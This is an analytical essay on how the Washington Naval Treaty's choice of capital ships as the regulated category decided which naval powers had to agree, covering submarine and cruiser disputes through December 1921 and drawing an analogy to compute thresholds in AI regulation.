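# How the choice of regulated weapon categories decided which naval powers mattered, and what it suggests about compute thresholds for AI

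## Background: ship types, the five naval powers and compute thresholds

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021), no earlier disarmament treaty had in practice limited the main warships of the great powers. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines the five powers could build.

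Few states could afford a battleship, but many had or wanted cruisers or submarines. In the 1920s, politicians and naval officers disagreed about which ships a treaty should limit and which governments would then have to sign it. A similar question has come up over artificial intelligence. A rule could cover just the AI models whose training takes an extremely large amount of computation. Few companies train models on that scale, so some people expect that such a rule could leave everyone else unaffected.

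### What the ships were for

Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) carried the heaviest guns in a fleet and were meant to fight other capital ships. Battleships had the thickest armour, and battlecruisers gave up some of it for speed. Cruisers were smaller and fast. They scouted for the battle fleet, and they also worked far from it on the trade routes, guarding merchant ships or hunting the enemy's. Destroyers were smaller still. They attacked big ships with torpedoes and protected their own side's big ships from enemy torpedo craft and submarines. Submarines could sink ships of any size, even in waters the enemy's surface fleet controlled, which made them attractive to navies with no hope of winning a surface battle. Aircraft carriers were so new that the negotiators at Washington classed every existing one as experimental.

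Navies measured their strength in battleships because no smaller ship could match one in a gun fight. A state that won the battle between the main fleets could send its cruisers anywhere and keep the enemy's in port, so on this reasoning the loser's smaller ships counted for little. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the interwar treaties, admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens believed before 1914 that a great power had to keep building and modernising battleships. The First World War weakened this belief but did not end it. The British and German battle fleets fought an indecisive battle off Jutland, while German submarines devastated British merchant shipping and brought the United States into the war. Even so, the Japanese parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history.

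Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he relied on naval experts' advice that capital-ship tonnage (the combined displacement, or weight, of a navy's capital ships) is a fair measure of navies' relative strength. He said the tonnage of "auxiliary" vessels, meaning cruisers, destroyers and submarines, should be in reasonable proportion to it. He proposed limiting these too, in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The limits were 450,000, 450,000 and 270,000 tons for cruisers and destroyers together, and 90,000, 90,000 and 54,000 tons for submarines.

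The argument about proportion holds for destroyers that screen a battle fleet, since their number grows with the fleet, but it is weak for cruisers on trade routes. The number of those a state needs depends on how much sea its merchant ships have to cross. Britain valued such ships more than America or Japan did, as 1914-1918-online notes, because it had to hold its empire's long sea lanes. A state with hardly any battleships may also want submarines most of all. The conference dropped the proposed limits on auxiliary vessels amid several disputes, including one between Britain and France over submarines.

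The Americans proposed no limit on naval aircraft, on the ground that a navy could readily adapt certain commercial aircraft and that a limit was therefore impracticable. Battleships were convenient to regulate both because of their price and because they had no civilian equivalent.

### Who came to Washington

Nine states took part in the conference, but only the five that signed the naval treaty negotiated naval limits. The other four, Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal, came to discuss the Pacific and the Far East. The American government sent formal invitations to London, Paris, Rome and Tokyo on 11 August 1921 and invited China to the Pacific talks the same day. It invited Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal on 4 October. Spain also wanted an invitation, but a July 1921 memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* records that an American official refused because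 invitations were going only to the principal Allied powers.

Hughes told the delegates that the five "control in the main the armament of the world", and the state of the world's fleets supports his claim. The U.S. Naval Institute counts eight great powers in 1914, all with powerful fleets, but only five in 1921, after Germany and Austria-Hungary had been defeated and Russia had collapsed into civil war. According to the U.S. State Department's notes to the peace treaty with Germany, in *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the ratios of the 1922 treaty and its 1930 successor covered about nine tenths of the world's naval armament.

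The five were far from equal, though. After the war only the United States, Britain and Japan were major naval powers, and 1914-1918-online gives a political reason for including France and Italy: Britain feared being the only European state under a naval treaty. Hughes's opening plan had no tonnage figures for either of them. The United States chose the parties in the summer, as the leading victors of the war, and Hughes announced the capital ship as the unit of measurement only in November, so the choice of category cannot by itself explain the list of parties. By 1921 the leading victors were also the states with the main battle fleets, which makes it hard to tell from the list alone which of these two facts determined who was invited.

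Germany was absent because the victors had already fixed the size of its navy. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 allowed it six battleships of old types, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers, twelve torpedo boats and no submarines. In June 1919, German crews sank ten of their battleships and five of their battlecruisers at Scapa Flow, the Scottish anchorage where the Allies were holding the ships. Replacement armoured ships could displace at most 10,000 tons, the threshold above which the Washington treaty would later class a warship as a capital ship. Germany used this allowance to build "pocket battleships", the first of which it laid down in 1928. The U.S. State Department calls their striking power comparable to that of a battleship.

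Soviet Russia was absent for a different reason, and its government objected. In a note of 19 July 1921, Chicherin, the commissar for foreign affairs, protested against a conference on the Pacific without a state that had a Pacific coast. He welcomed disarmament in principle, doubted that anyone could guarantee it, and warned that Russia would ignore decisions in which it had no part. Hughes gave his reasons, none of which concerned ships, in a September reply to the Far Eastern Republic, a separate government in Siberia that had also asked for a seat. The Waikato Times reported in *Later* (1921) that he thought the whole conference must look after Russian interests as a "moral trusteeship" because there was no single recognised Russian government.

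Germany therefore remained under strict limits despite being outside the Washington treaty, whereas Russia, also outside it, had none. The five powers could accept Russia's absence because a country in civil war could not build battleships. If the treaty had focused on submarines, that absence would probably have been harder to ignore.

### The terms of the treaty

The treaty's central line, as given in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a capital ship. For ships built from then on, the term covers any warship, except an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. A 5,000-ton coastal ship with a single 12-inch gun would count, and so would an 11,000-ton ship with only light guns. Tonnage here means "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, ammunition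 and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, so the fuel a navy needed to cross the Pacific did not count against its allowance.

The treaty gave each power one total for capital ships and another for aircraft carriers. It also named the capital ships that each could keep for the time being.

| Power | Capital ships on the list | Capital-ship total (tons) | Carrier total (tons) |
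|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals were in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.67 each for France and Italy. (The U.S. State Department's notes list 1.75, but 175,000 tons is a third of 525,000, which gives 1.67.) In carriers, France and Italy had about 2.2 each. The totals were ceilings that applied once new ships had replaced old ones, so some of the listed fleets began above them. Britain's 22 ships, for example, totaled 580,450 tons against a ceiling of 525,000.

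The five navies could keep seventy capital ships in total, and the list of their names fit on three printed pages. A list of the world's destroyers or submarines would have been longer and harder for a rival's naval attaché to check.

A new capital ship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun above 16 inches. The powers agreed to stop building new ones for ten years from 12 November 1921, with some exceptions. The United States could finish two ships already under construction, Britain could build two, and France and Italy could each start new tonnage in 1927, 1929 and 1931. After the pause, a new ship could only replace one that was at least twenty years old or had been lost by accident. These terms required real sacrifices, since the United States had already spent over $330 million on the fifteen unfinished ships that Hughes had offered to scrap in his opening speech.

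Carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons each, except that every power could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total carrier tonnage. For these two, it could use the hulls of capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Carriers could not carry guns larger than 8 inches.

The treaty placed only two restrictions on all other fighting ships. None could exceed 10,000 tons, and none laid down in future could carry a gun above 8 inches. The definition of a capital ship used the same two figures, so a ship that exceeded either one counted against its country's capital ship total. Governments could order as many cruisers just within these limits as they could pay for. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* page notes that the treaty did not limit the number of destroyers or submarines either.

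A shipyard in one of the five countries could build a warship for a state outside the treaty only within the treaty's limits on size and guns, and its government had to tell the other four about the order. None of the five could sell or give a warship to a foreign navy. Hughes had first proposed to forbid building for foreign customers altogether, but under the final rule an outsider with enough money could still order a 35,000-ton battleship from a British or American yard. A party that thought an outsider's fleet materially affected its security could call the five together to reconsider the terms. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and from the end of 1934 any party could end it by giving two years' notice.

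### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common estimate for language models is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word-pieces in its training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion values on 10 trillion word-pieces takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or the company that develops it. Current laws in the European Union and California use such thresholds.

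Battleships and very large training runs are both so expensive that a rule covering only them applies to few actors. But the 1922 treaty rationed capital ships among the governments that owned them, while a compute threshold usually triggers duties for companies, such as testing or reporting.

Even where a high price limits who can build a regulated item, it doesn't determine whom the rule binds or who can defeat its purpose from outside. A different treaty had decided the first of these for Germany. As for the second, a state without a single modern battleship could still buy submarines and threaten the merchant ships that a battle fleet was supposed to protect.

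## The view that the price of a ship decided who had to agree

In February 1927 the United States invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a naval conference at Geneva to limit the types of ship that the 1922 treaty had left unrestricted. France declined, and its foreign minister, Aristide Briand, gave the reply to the American ambassador on 15 February. *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State* (1927) contains the ambassador's translation of the reply, which plainly states the view that the kind of ship decides who has to agree.

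The French government wrote that a few navies could reasonably make an agreement about battleships among themselves, because "practically, they are the only ones to possess any". But most states cared more about light vessels than about any other kind of ship, and all the world's navies had an interest in joining a discussion of them. An Italian delegate had already argued at Washington in 1921 that five navies could not settle the future of the submarine.

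Briand's argument was about who had the ships, and he did not mention what they cost. The view based on price holds that few states had battleships because few could afford them, and that many had cruisers or submarines because those were cheap.

France had other reasons to refuse. The Preparatory Commission, a League of Nations body, had spent ten months preparing a general disarmament conference. The French thought a separate deal among the five would take the naval question away from the Commission and leave smaller states facing rules they had no chance to discuss. France also wanted to tie naval limits to limits on armies and air forces, and to give each state a total tonnage that it could divide among ship types as it liked, but the American plan did neither. France would probably have declined however many states owned submarines, so the note is poor evidence that it refused because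 light vessels had spread. The note's claim about the world's fleets could still be correct, and a count of ships can test it.

### Which states had which ships

Anyone counting the navies of the 1920s has to decide which ships to include, and counting only the biggest leaves out most navies. Crisher and Souva's *Power at Sea* describes a dataset of the world's navies from 1865 to 2011 that covers 73 countries. For 1906 to 1946, it includes every submarine and aircraft carrier but leaves out most small surface warships. It counts battleships and submarines separately, but not cruisers. An older dataset by Modelski and Thompson (1988), which scholars often use, covers only the great powers and one or two types of ship at a time. Crisher and Souva think that a fair measure of naval strength, especially for smaller countries, needs to include more than capital ships.

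There were many navies to overlook. The League of Nations' *Armaments Year-Book* (1924) covered 31 states, counting the whole British Empire as one. At least twenty had a section on their navy, though Albania did not.

The table below shows the number of owners at two dates. The top row combines dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. Dreadnoughts were the type of battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, with main guns all of one heavy calibre.

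| Type of ship | Owners at the start of 1925 | Owners at the start of 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers | 11: Britain, United States, Japan, France, Italy, Soviet Russia, Spain, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Turkey | The same 11 |
| Cruisers | About 20: the 11 above, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Greece, Portugal, Peru, China | About 20: much the same states, with Yugoslavia a new owner |
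| Submarines | 14: Britain, United States, Japan, France, Italy, Soviet Russia, Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Brazil, Chile | 19: the 14 of 1925, Greece, Turkey, Peru, Latvia, Yugoslavia |

The cruiser figures are approximate because navies called very different ships cruisers. Gogin's *Changes in structure of world navies in 1922* lists a Norwegian cruiser of 1,427 tons and a Danish one of 1,282 tons. Both dated from the 1890s and left service in 1928. The largest cruisers the 1922 treaty allowed were about seven times as heavy.

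Battleships are no easier to count. *Argentina 01 January 1925*, a page from a fleet register, lists two 1,500-ton ironclads from 1875 as "battleships" alongside the country's two dreadnoughts. Germany and Greece still had pre-dreadnought battleships. Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark had small, slow coast-defence ships with guns above 8 inches, and under the treaty a new ship with such guns counted as a capital ship. If all of these are counted, about seventeen states owned capital ships in 1925, more than owned submarines.

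Taken literally, the French claim was wrong. Eleven states had modern battleships, and only three more had submarines in 1925. The claim looks better if one counts ships. The five treaty powers could keep seventy capital ships, about 86 percent of the total. The other six owners had eleven dreadnoughts between them: Russia had three in usable condition, Spain, Argentina and Brazil had two each, Chile had one, and Turkey had one that was damaged and out of action for most of the decade. Most of these eleven ships carried guns of 12 inches or less, and the Chilean ship had 14-inch guns, while the two new British battleships would have nine 16-inch guns each. This advantage in numbers and guns is presumably what Briand meant by "practically".

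But the five also had most of the submarines. The Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1931), using figures from a London newspaper, lists 59 for Britain, 107 for the United States, 54 for France and 40 for Italy at the end of 1931, a total of 260 without Japan's. The same four countries were building another 90. Time's *Vendors of Death* reported that Brazil had four at about that time. If having nearly all of a type entitled the five to settle its future, it is hard to see why they could settle the future of battleships but not of submarines.

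Submarines differed from battleships in two ways. First, they were spreading to more navies. Between 1925 and 1930 five states acquired submarines and none acquired its first battleship. In 1928 alone, by Gogin's list, Greece added one submarine and Spain, Turkey and Peru added two each. Second, two old battleships could not fight a fleet of eighteen, but two submarines could sink one of its ships or keep it away from a stretch of coast. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* records that an advisory committee reporting to the American delegation in December 1921 called the submarine "particularly an instrument of weak naval powers". The committee reasoned that a navy that dominates the surface prefers to fight there, while a weaker one has to look for surprise. Italy's government similarly described the submarine as the only weapon with some chance against battleships,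 which the less powerful navies did not possess, according to a summary of national positions reproduced by the Comms Museum.

Small navies were interested in submarines partly because they had no battleships, or none worth much, which a count of owners does not show.

### What the ships cost

Estimates from 1922 differ on the price of each of the two battleships that Britain could build under the treaty. Rockwell and Heffernan's *Professional Notes*, a digest of the naval press for American officers, reprinted a newspaper report from October that each would cost about $40 million. In July, Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, had told the House of Lords that each ship would cost £6.5 million, or about £8 million with stores and reserves. At the 1922 exchange rate, these were about $29 million and $36 million, so the newspaper's figure was probably a little high.

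In 1927, Time magazine put the price of a treaty cruiser, one built to the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, at about $10 million. A navy could therefore buy three or four of the largest cruisers for the price of one battleship. The price per ton, however, was nearly the same. The cruiser cost about $1,000 a ton, while a 35,000-ton battleship cost about $1,140 a ton at a price of $40 million, or about $1,030 on Lord Lee's higher figure. Battleships were expensive mostly because they were big, so a treaty that limited tonnage also roughly limited spending.

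The price of a submarine can only be estimated. The Greek boat of 1928 displaced 775 tons, and submarines cost more per ton than surface ships because they need separate machinery for the surface and under water. If a ton of submarine cost two or three times as much as a ton of battleship, the Greek boat would have cost between $1.8 million and $2.7 million, and one battleship would have cost as much as 15 to 23 of them. The true number could lie outside that range, but even a large error would leave the submarine far cheaper.

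Running costs were even lower. The American advisory committee put the yearly cost of 100,000 tons of submarines, fully manned and ready, at about $30 million. That is $300 a ton, or about $230,000 a year for a boat the size of Greece's.

A small state could also buy submarines one or two at a time, whereas even a single battleship cost $30 million or $40 million, plus the price of a dock for repairs. Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2021) build a formal model around such costs in the *Journal of Historical Political Economy*. They argue that sea power is more concentrated than land power because naval warfare has high fixed costs and requires a lot of capital. They find support for the model in data on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The model covers whole navies, but its reasoning should apply most strongly to the largest ships.

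It also applies to large cruisers, which weakens the French argument. By Time's count in mid-1927, Britain had 14 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Japan 4, France 3 and Italy 2, and the United States had 2 under construction. Briand's "light vessels" therefore included $10 million cruisers that only the five had or were building, as well as small submarines that Peru could buy. What France said about light vessels was true of submarines, destroyers and small cruisers. But if the American proposal had dealt only with the largest cruisers, the five could have claimed to be practically the only owners of those too, and the French objection would have lost most of its force.

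### Yards, guns, docks and crews

Even in Britain, a battleship required large enough yards and docks as well as money. Rockwell and Heffernan reprinted an article from *The Engineer*, a British trade journal, which explained that the government's dockyards at Portsmouth and Devonport could not build a 35,000-ton ship. The largest warships they had built displaced 27,500 tons. Enlarging the slips, the sloping berths where hulls are built, would have taken nearly two years, so the Admiralty turned to private firms. Finished ships also needed docks for repairs. The battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons the largest warship afloat, could enter a dock at only one British naval yard, Rosyth.

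The guns and armour were harder for a newcomer to make than the hull. A yard that built ocean liners could learn to build a large hull, but no civilian customer wanted a 16-inch gun or a foot of hardened steel plate. Few countries had works that could make them, and those works needed steady orders. Before the treaty the Admiralty had planned four battlecruisers larger than the *Hood*, and one year's estimates included £810,000 to manufacture their guns and £800,000 for shells. A navy also had to find the crew. Each Argentine dreadnought carried 1,130 men, many of them specialists in gunnery or engines, whereas a small submarine needed a few dozen.

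The treaty also made it harder for the few countries that could build battleships in 1922 to retain that ability. *The Engineer* observed that the treaty had cut Britain's planned new battleship tonnage from about 190,000 tons to 70,000 and removed any prospect of more orders for years. With so little work, firms had no reason to keep all their armour plants and gun shops.

The barriers were much lower for submarines. Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway all built their own. Turkey received two boats from a Rotterdam yard in 1928, so a state that wanted submarines did not need to order them from one of the five treaty powers.

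The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general account of such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on its financial and organisational demands. The financial demand is how much each unit of the equipment costs, and whether its makers can draw on technology that civilian industry already uses. The organisational demand is how far a military has to change its training, its careers and its idea of its main task. High costs exclude poor states, but large organisational demands can hold back rich ones too, and they favour young organisations and those that experiment. One of his main cases is the aircraft carrier, which very few navies learned to use well even after its workings were public knowledge.

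By Horowitz's measures, the dreadnought was financially very demanding. It required special plant, and its heaviest parts had little civilian use. Its organisational demands were moderate for a navy that already had battleships, because crews and officers could reuse much of their experience. His theory therefore predicts that money and industry, more than habit, decided who had dreadnoughts, which fits the 1920s fairly well. Horowitz also expects a state that cannot adopt a new weapon to look for an ally that has it or for a way to counter it, such as using submarines against battleships.

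But he writes about who acquires a weapon, and does not claim to explain who has to sign a treaty about it. A state may be able to spoil an agreement without having the weapon, or may have it and make no difference to the agreement.

### States that owned battleships but could not build them

The six owners outside the treaty are the obvious objection to Briand. Five of them had acquired their ships with a good deal of foreign help. Brazil ordered two dreadnoughts from British yards, and Argentina responded by ordering two from American yards. Chile's ship was built in Britain. Turkey had the *Goeben*, a German battlecruiser that took refuge at Constantinople in 1914 and joined the Turkish fleet. Spain built its dreadnoughts at home, at Ferrol, but used British designs and guns in a yard that British firms partly owned. Only Soviet Russia, of the six, had a battleship industry that was largely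 its own. It had inherited dreadnoughts the tsar's government had built in St Petersburg, but after revolution and civil war its industry was in no state to start another ship.

None of the six laid down a new capital ship while the Washington treaty was in force. Those with money for their navies spent it on other things. The Naval Historical Society of Australia describes an Argentine programme, made law in 1926, that modernised the navy's two dreadnoughts and added two heavy cruisers, a light cruiser, twelve destroyers and its first three submarines. The first modern warships from Argentine yards, built between the wars, were nine dispatch and patrol vessels, so the yards were far from able to build a battleship. In the early 1930s, during a coffee crisis, Brazil's president authorised the purchase of two cruisers, eight gunboats, seven submarines and six submarine tenders, but no battleship.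 These choices are good evidence for the French view of where such states' interest lay, even though these are the states that seem to contradict it.

Under the treaty, it also mattered whether a state could build the battleships it owned. In the 1920s, a state that could not build them in practice had to order them from a yard in one of the five countries. The treaty's rules on foreign orders therefore let the five control the quality of an outsider's next battleship and learn of it years before it was finished, even though the outsider had not signed. They had no such control over submarines, which outsiders could order from Rotterdam.

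Still, a single battleship could matter a great deal to a neighbour. When naval experts met in Rome in February 1924, Greece asked for the same tonnage as Turkey. The League had called the meeting to extend the Washington treaty's principles to other navies. Time reported that sixteen powers discussed the positions of ten outsiders: Russia, Chile, Brazil, Argentina, Spain, Norway, Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and Greece. The experts met in private, but *Conference on Naval Strength* (1924), a newspaper account available on Papers Past, draws on what leaked out.

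| State | Tonnage the conference was reportedly ready to allow |
|---|---|
| Spain | 80,000 (it had asked for 105,000) |
| Brazil, Chile, Argentina | 80,000 each, if Argentina agreed |
| Sweden | 60,000, its existing tonnage |
| Netherlands | 26,000 |
| Denmark | 18,000 |
| Norway | 16,000 |
| Greece | The same as Turkey |
| Russia | No decision (it had asked for 490,000) |

These figures are only a rough guide, because the account does not divide them by type of ship and the reporter got them second-hand. They still show that the outsiders wanted more than the five had hoped. The aim had been to freeze navies at their existing size, and of the northern states only Sweden accepted that. Russia argued that it needed four fleets because it faced four seas. The 490,000 tons it wanted was nearly as much as the treaty allowed either Britain or the United States in capital ships. Neither Turkey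 nor Argentina had an official representative present.

Briand warned that the countries outside the five powers had refused at the Rome conference to accept even the principles for battleships, so they would hardly accept rules for lighter ships that the five had made without them. But he also claimed that practically no country outside the five had battleships. If so, the five didn't need the others' consent on battleships, and the refusal at Rome should have been harmless.

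Leaving the other countries out of the treaty turned out to be harmless. Russia did not build its four fleets in the 1920s, Brazil and Chile did not start new battleships, and none of the five treaty powers used an outsider's battleships as a reason to leave. The outsiders posed no threat partly because they were poor and lacked shipyards. The pause in building among the five may also have helped, because it gave the outsiders less to keep up with.

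The French claim therefore holds only for building ships. Eleven states owned modern battleships, but hardly any outside the five could have built a new one in the 1920s, and the treaty could work without those that couldn't. At least ten states, including the five, could build submarines, and the number that owned them was rising. Price explains much of this difference, but the war also contributed by removing Germany and Austria-Hungary as builders and crippling Russia.

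The step from there to "all the navies of the world" is much weaker. A country can have an interest in a subject without being able to block agreement on it. Britain could have accepted a limit on its cruisers without asking what Peru would do, because no fleet that Peru could afford would have threatened British trade. In 1927, Time explained why the Geneva conference would be unable to limit submarines seriously by pointing to the absence of France and Italy, which both relied on the submarine as their trump weapon, rather than to the small navies. France and Italy had counted for little in battleships, but France was already one of the leading submarine powers, and its disagreement with Britain had begun at Washington, well before anyone consulted Peru or Latvia.

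## Britain, France and the submarine at Washington, 1921–1922

Hughes's plan to limit every type of fighting ship shrank to capital ships and carriers because the five powers could not agree about the rest. They disagreed most about submarines, which Britain proposed to abolish. France, the United States, Italy and Japan all opposed abolition, and Britain would probably have kept its cruisers unlimited in any case. The usual short account, in which submarines and cruisers stayed unlimited because France refused Britain's proposal, therefore gives France too much of the blame.

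### The American plan and the first British reply

Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* follows the dispute through the conference's minutes and the papers of American officials. Before the conference, the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the U.S. Navy Department, worked out what the American navy needed. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, later recalled that the Board's plans would have increased American armaments. He and Admiral William Pratt decided to start instead from the strength each navy already had.

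The submarine figures came from a small American naval committee on which both men sat. In October it recommended the tonnages that Hughes would announce for the United States, Britain and Japan, and 54,000 tons each for France and Italy. The Americans later put the French and Italian shares at 31,500 tons each, according to an answer in the UK Parliament by Leo Amery, a junior minister at the Admiralty. That was 35 percent of the British figure, close to the share France and Italy received in capital ships.

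American officers had also considered abolition. A Captain Schofield drafted a proposal to destroy all submarines, reasoning that this would hardly change the relative strength of navies and would save them the cost of anti-submarine vessels. His colleagues paid it little attention. Captain Bemis, of the navy's submarine section, opposed abolition chiefly because he thought it impossible, since no country would respect a "scrap of paper" when its life was at stake. He added that Britain would naturally be glad to outlaw one of the two weapons that challenged its supremacy. Roosevelt agreed with Bemis and wrote that, in a war against the world, submarines would be most valuable against the two island empires, Britain and Japan.

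Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, replied to Hughes in public on 15 November. He accepted the ratio, but the British wanted to limit only the battle fleet and to build cruisers and other auxiliaries freely. He also thought the submarine allowance was too large, and suggested that the conference might ban the biggest boats, which he thought were meant only for attack. He mentioned abolishing submarines altogether only in passing, as perhaps impossible and perhaps undesirable. Within two days the British had proposed halving Hughes's submarine allowances to 45,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 27,000 for Japan.

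Captain Cannon, of Roosevelt's staff, advised against the cut. He argued that the United States needed submarines to defend its Pacific islands, and that the British fleet would be freer to attack if there were few submarines in the world. Because submarines endangered Britain, merely allowing them by treaty "might prevent Great Britain from going to war".

### Capital ships first

The British and American delegations put off the submarine question until they had a provisional settlement on capital ships. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records Hughes explaining this order of business to the French ambassador on 5 December. Hughes said that Britain, the United States and Japan could go on building against each other, but that the war had left France unable to do so. He said nothing could happen until those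 three agreed on a ratio, though a complete agreement would also have to include France and Italy.

The three settled their ratio on 15 December. The next day, as The Spectator (1921) reported, the French caused an uproar by claiming the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, or 350,000 tons in all, so that their fleet would equal Japan's. Hughes appealed directly to Briand, the French prime minister, who within days accepted 175,000 tons, but accepted the ratio only for capital ships. *France Accepts Ratio*, a newspaper cable of 20 December, says France rejected the ratio for "defensive ships", which it lists as cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines. That night Albert Sarraut, the French minister for the colonies, asked for more small craft than the capital-ship ratio would allow France, according to another cable, *Naval Limitation*.

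Because the delegates discussed submarines after battleships, France had already made its concession on battleships and expected something in return, while Britain had an agreement it did not want to lose. In a speech reported in *Case for Abolition*, Lord Lee of the Admiralty said that the five powers had agreed on capital ships but that none of them had committed itself on anything smaller.

### The debate on abolition, 22–24 December

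Lee made the British case on 22 December. He argued that the war had shown that the submarine's real value lay in destroying merchant ships, which in practice meant murder and piracy. The submarine was also the only type of ship that the conference was being asked to let multiply. By his calculation, the American plan would let Japan add 21,800 tons of submarines, Britain 9,500 and the United States 6,500. He offered to scrap Britain's whole submarine fleet of 80,000 tons, which he called the largest in the world, if the others would scrap theirs. Amery's figures support that ranking if boats under construction are excluded, with about 70,000 tons in service for Britain and about 54,000 for the United States.

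Lee also told the committee that if Britain lost the argument for abolition, it would not endanger the agreement on capital ships and would welcome any reduction it could get. He had already told Roosevelt privately that the British would not leave the conference if they lost. The other delegations could therefore refuse abolition without risking anything they wanted.

Sarraut answered that the submarine was an excellent defensive weapon for a country without a large battle fleet, and that France needed it all the more after its sacrifices in capital ships. He said Germany's conduct justified condemning Germany but not the submarine. France would not accept abolition, a total below what it considered its minimum, or a limit on the size of each boat.

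Senator Carlo Schanzer, for Italy, also called the submarine defensive and said that Italy needed it to protect the sea routes it depended on. He argued, as Briand would in 1927, that five navies could not settle a question that concerned so many others. Masanao Hanihara, for Japan, said that any weapon could become illegitimate if used without restriction, and that submarines gave an island country an effective defence at fairly low cost. Japan wanted stricter rules for their use, and Hanihara did not object to five navies settling the question.

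Hughes read out the report of his delegation's advisory committee rather than stating an American position of his own. The report found the submarine legitimate as a scout and against warships, and concluded that the United States needed a large submarine force. The committee was supposed to represent American public opinion, but Douglas doubts that it did, because its findings closely resembled the General Board's private memoranda.

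Three years earlier, at the Paris peace talks, the United States had favoured abolishing submarines. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association that publishes submarine history, French and Italian opposition had prevented a unanimous decision. By the Washington conference, the United States no longer supported abolition, and neither did any of the other four powers except Britain.

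The next day Admiral de Bon, the chief French naval adviser, disputed Lee's claim that submarines did little against warships. As reported in the Taranaki Daily News's *Submarines* (1921), he pointed out that France and Italy had lost battleships and cruisers to them, and that at the Dardanelles they had hampered the Allied ships bombarding the shore. He called attacks on enemy merchant shipping an effective and accepted method of war, especially for nations without a powerful navy, provided that crews kept within the laws of humanity. Navies had once dreaded the torpedo boat in the same way, he said, but had learned to deal with it. He also said that any power that wanted a submarine force needed at least ninety boats of 1,000 tons each.

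Balfour thought the French admiral had revealed France's intentions by treating merchant ships as a main target. The American advisory committee had approved of submarines on the understanding that law could restrain their use against such ships. Balfour then tried to win over Italy, saying that any of its five maritime neighbours could blockade it with submarines alone. Britain had supplied 3,676 auxiliary craft for the war against the U-boat, France 257 and Italy 288. In another such war, he argued, France would depend on British vessels to get help across the sea, and it was now compelling Britain to build them.

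He also claimed that allowing submarines would let many more states adopt an aggressive policy at sea. Briand later cited the weak navies' interest in submarines as a reason to give them a say. Balfour concluded that the strong navies should get rid of the submarine while they could.

On the morning of 24 December Sarraut took up Schanzer's argument. He said France's fears concerned powers that were not at the conference, and asked whether anyone should deny submarines to smaller nations while others kept costly fleets. According to *France's Fears*, the Hokitika Guardian's account of the meeting, he proposed a general conference of all the countries interested in submarines. Balfour asked whom France was building against. He argued that if France feared German submarines, Germany must have broken the Treaty of Versailles, and that submarines could not stop other submarines in any case. He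 thought that a condemnation by the five powers alone would still carry moral weight with countries not represented.

Hughes then closed the discussion. He said he had not yet heard an answer to the British argument, but that abolition could not succeed with opinion so divided. France had opposed abolition most openly, but Italy, Japan and the American naval advisers would still have opposed it if France had given way.

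### The offers of tonnage

Hughes immediately proposed limits under which the United States and Britain would come down to 60,000 tons each and the other three powers would keep what they had. The table compares this offer with his earlier plan and with the existing fleets, as Amery gave them to the House of Commons.

| Power | Submarines built and building (tons) | First American plan (tons) | Offer of 24 December (tons) | Response |
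|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94,600 | 90,000 | 60,000 | Made the offer |
| Britain | 80,476 | 90,000 | 60,000 | Accepted |
| Japan | 32,219 | 54,000 | 31,452 | Refused, and held to 54,000 |
| France | 30,873 | 31,500 (added later) | 31,391 | Referred it to Paris, then demanded 90,000 |
| Italy | 20,257 | 31,500 (added later) | 21,000 | Ready to accept 31,500 if France had no more |

The British had been counting submarines' surface displacement, and the Americans their submerged displacement, which is larger because a submarine takes in seawater to dive. Lee's calculation of 22 December implies an American submarine fleet of 83,500 tons, while Hughes's offer two days later implies one of about 95,000. The first American plan would have let the United States build more submarines by the lower count but required a small cut by the higher one. Without a common standard, a limit of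 60,000 tons would have allowed more submarines to a navy that counted surface displacement. Balfour asked for such a standard, and the committee appointed two naval experts from each delegation to find one.

Italy and Japan turned down the offer, as France did. Italy's reply was the easiest to meet. Schanzer called 21,000 tons quite insufficient, noting that Italy had scrapped thirty submarines since the armistice, and asked for 31,500 tons and equality with France. Hanihara would not go below the 54,000 tons that Hughes had originally proposed for Japan, which would have let it increase its submarine fleet by about two thirds.

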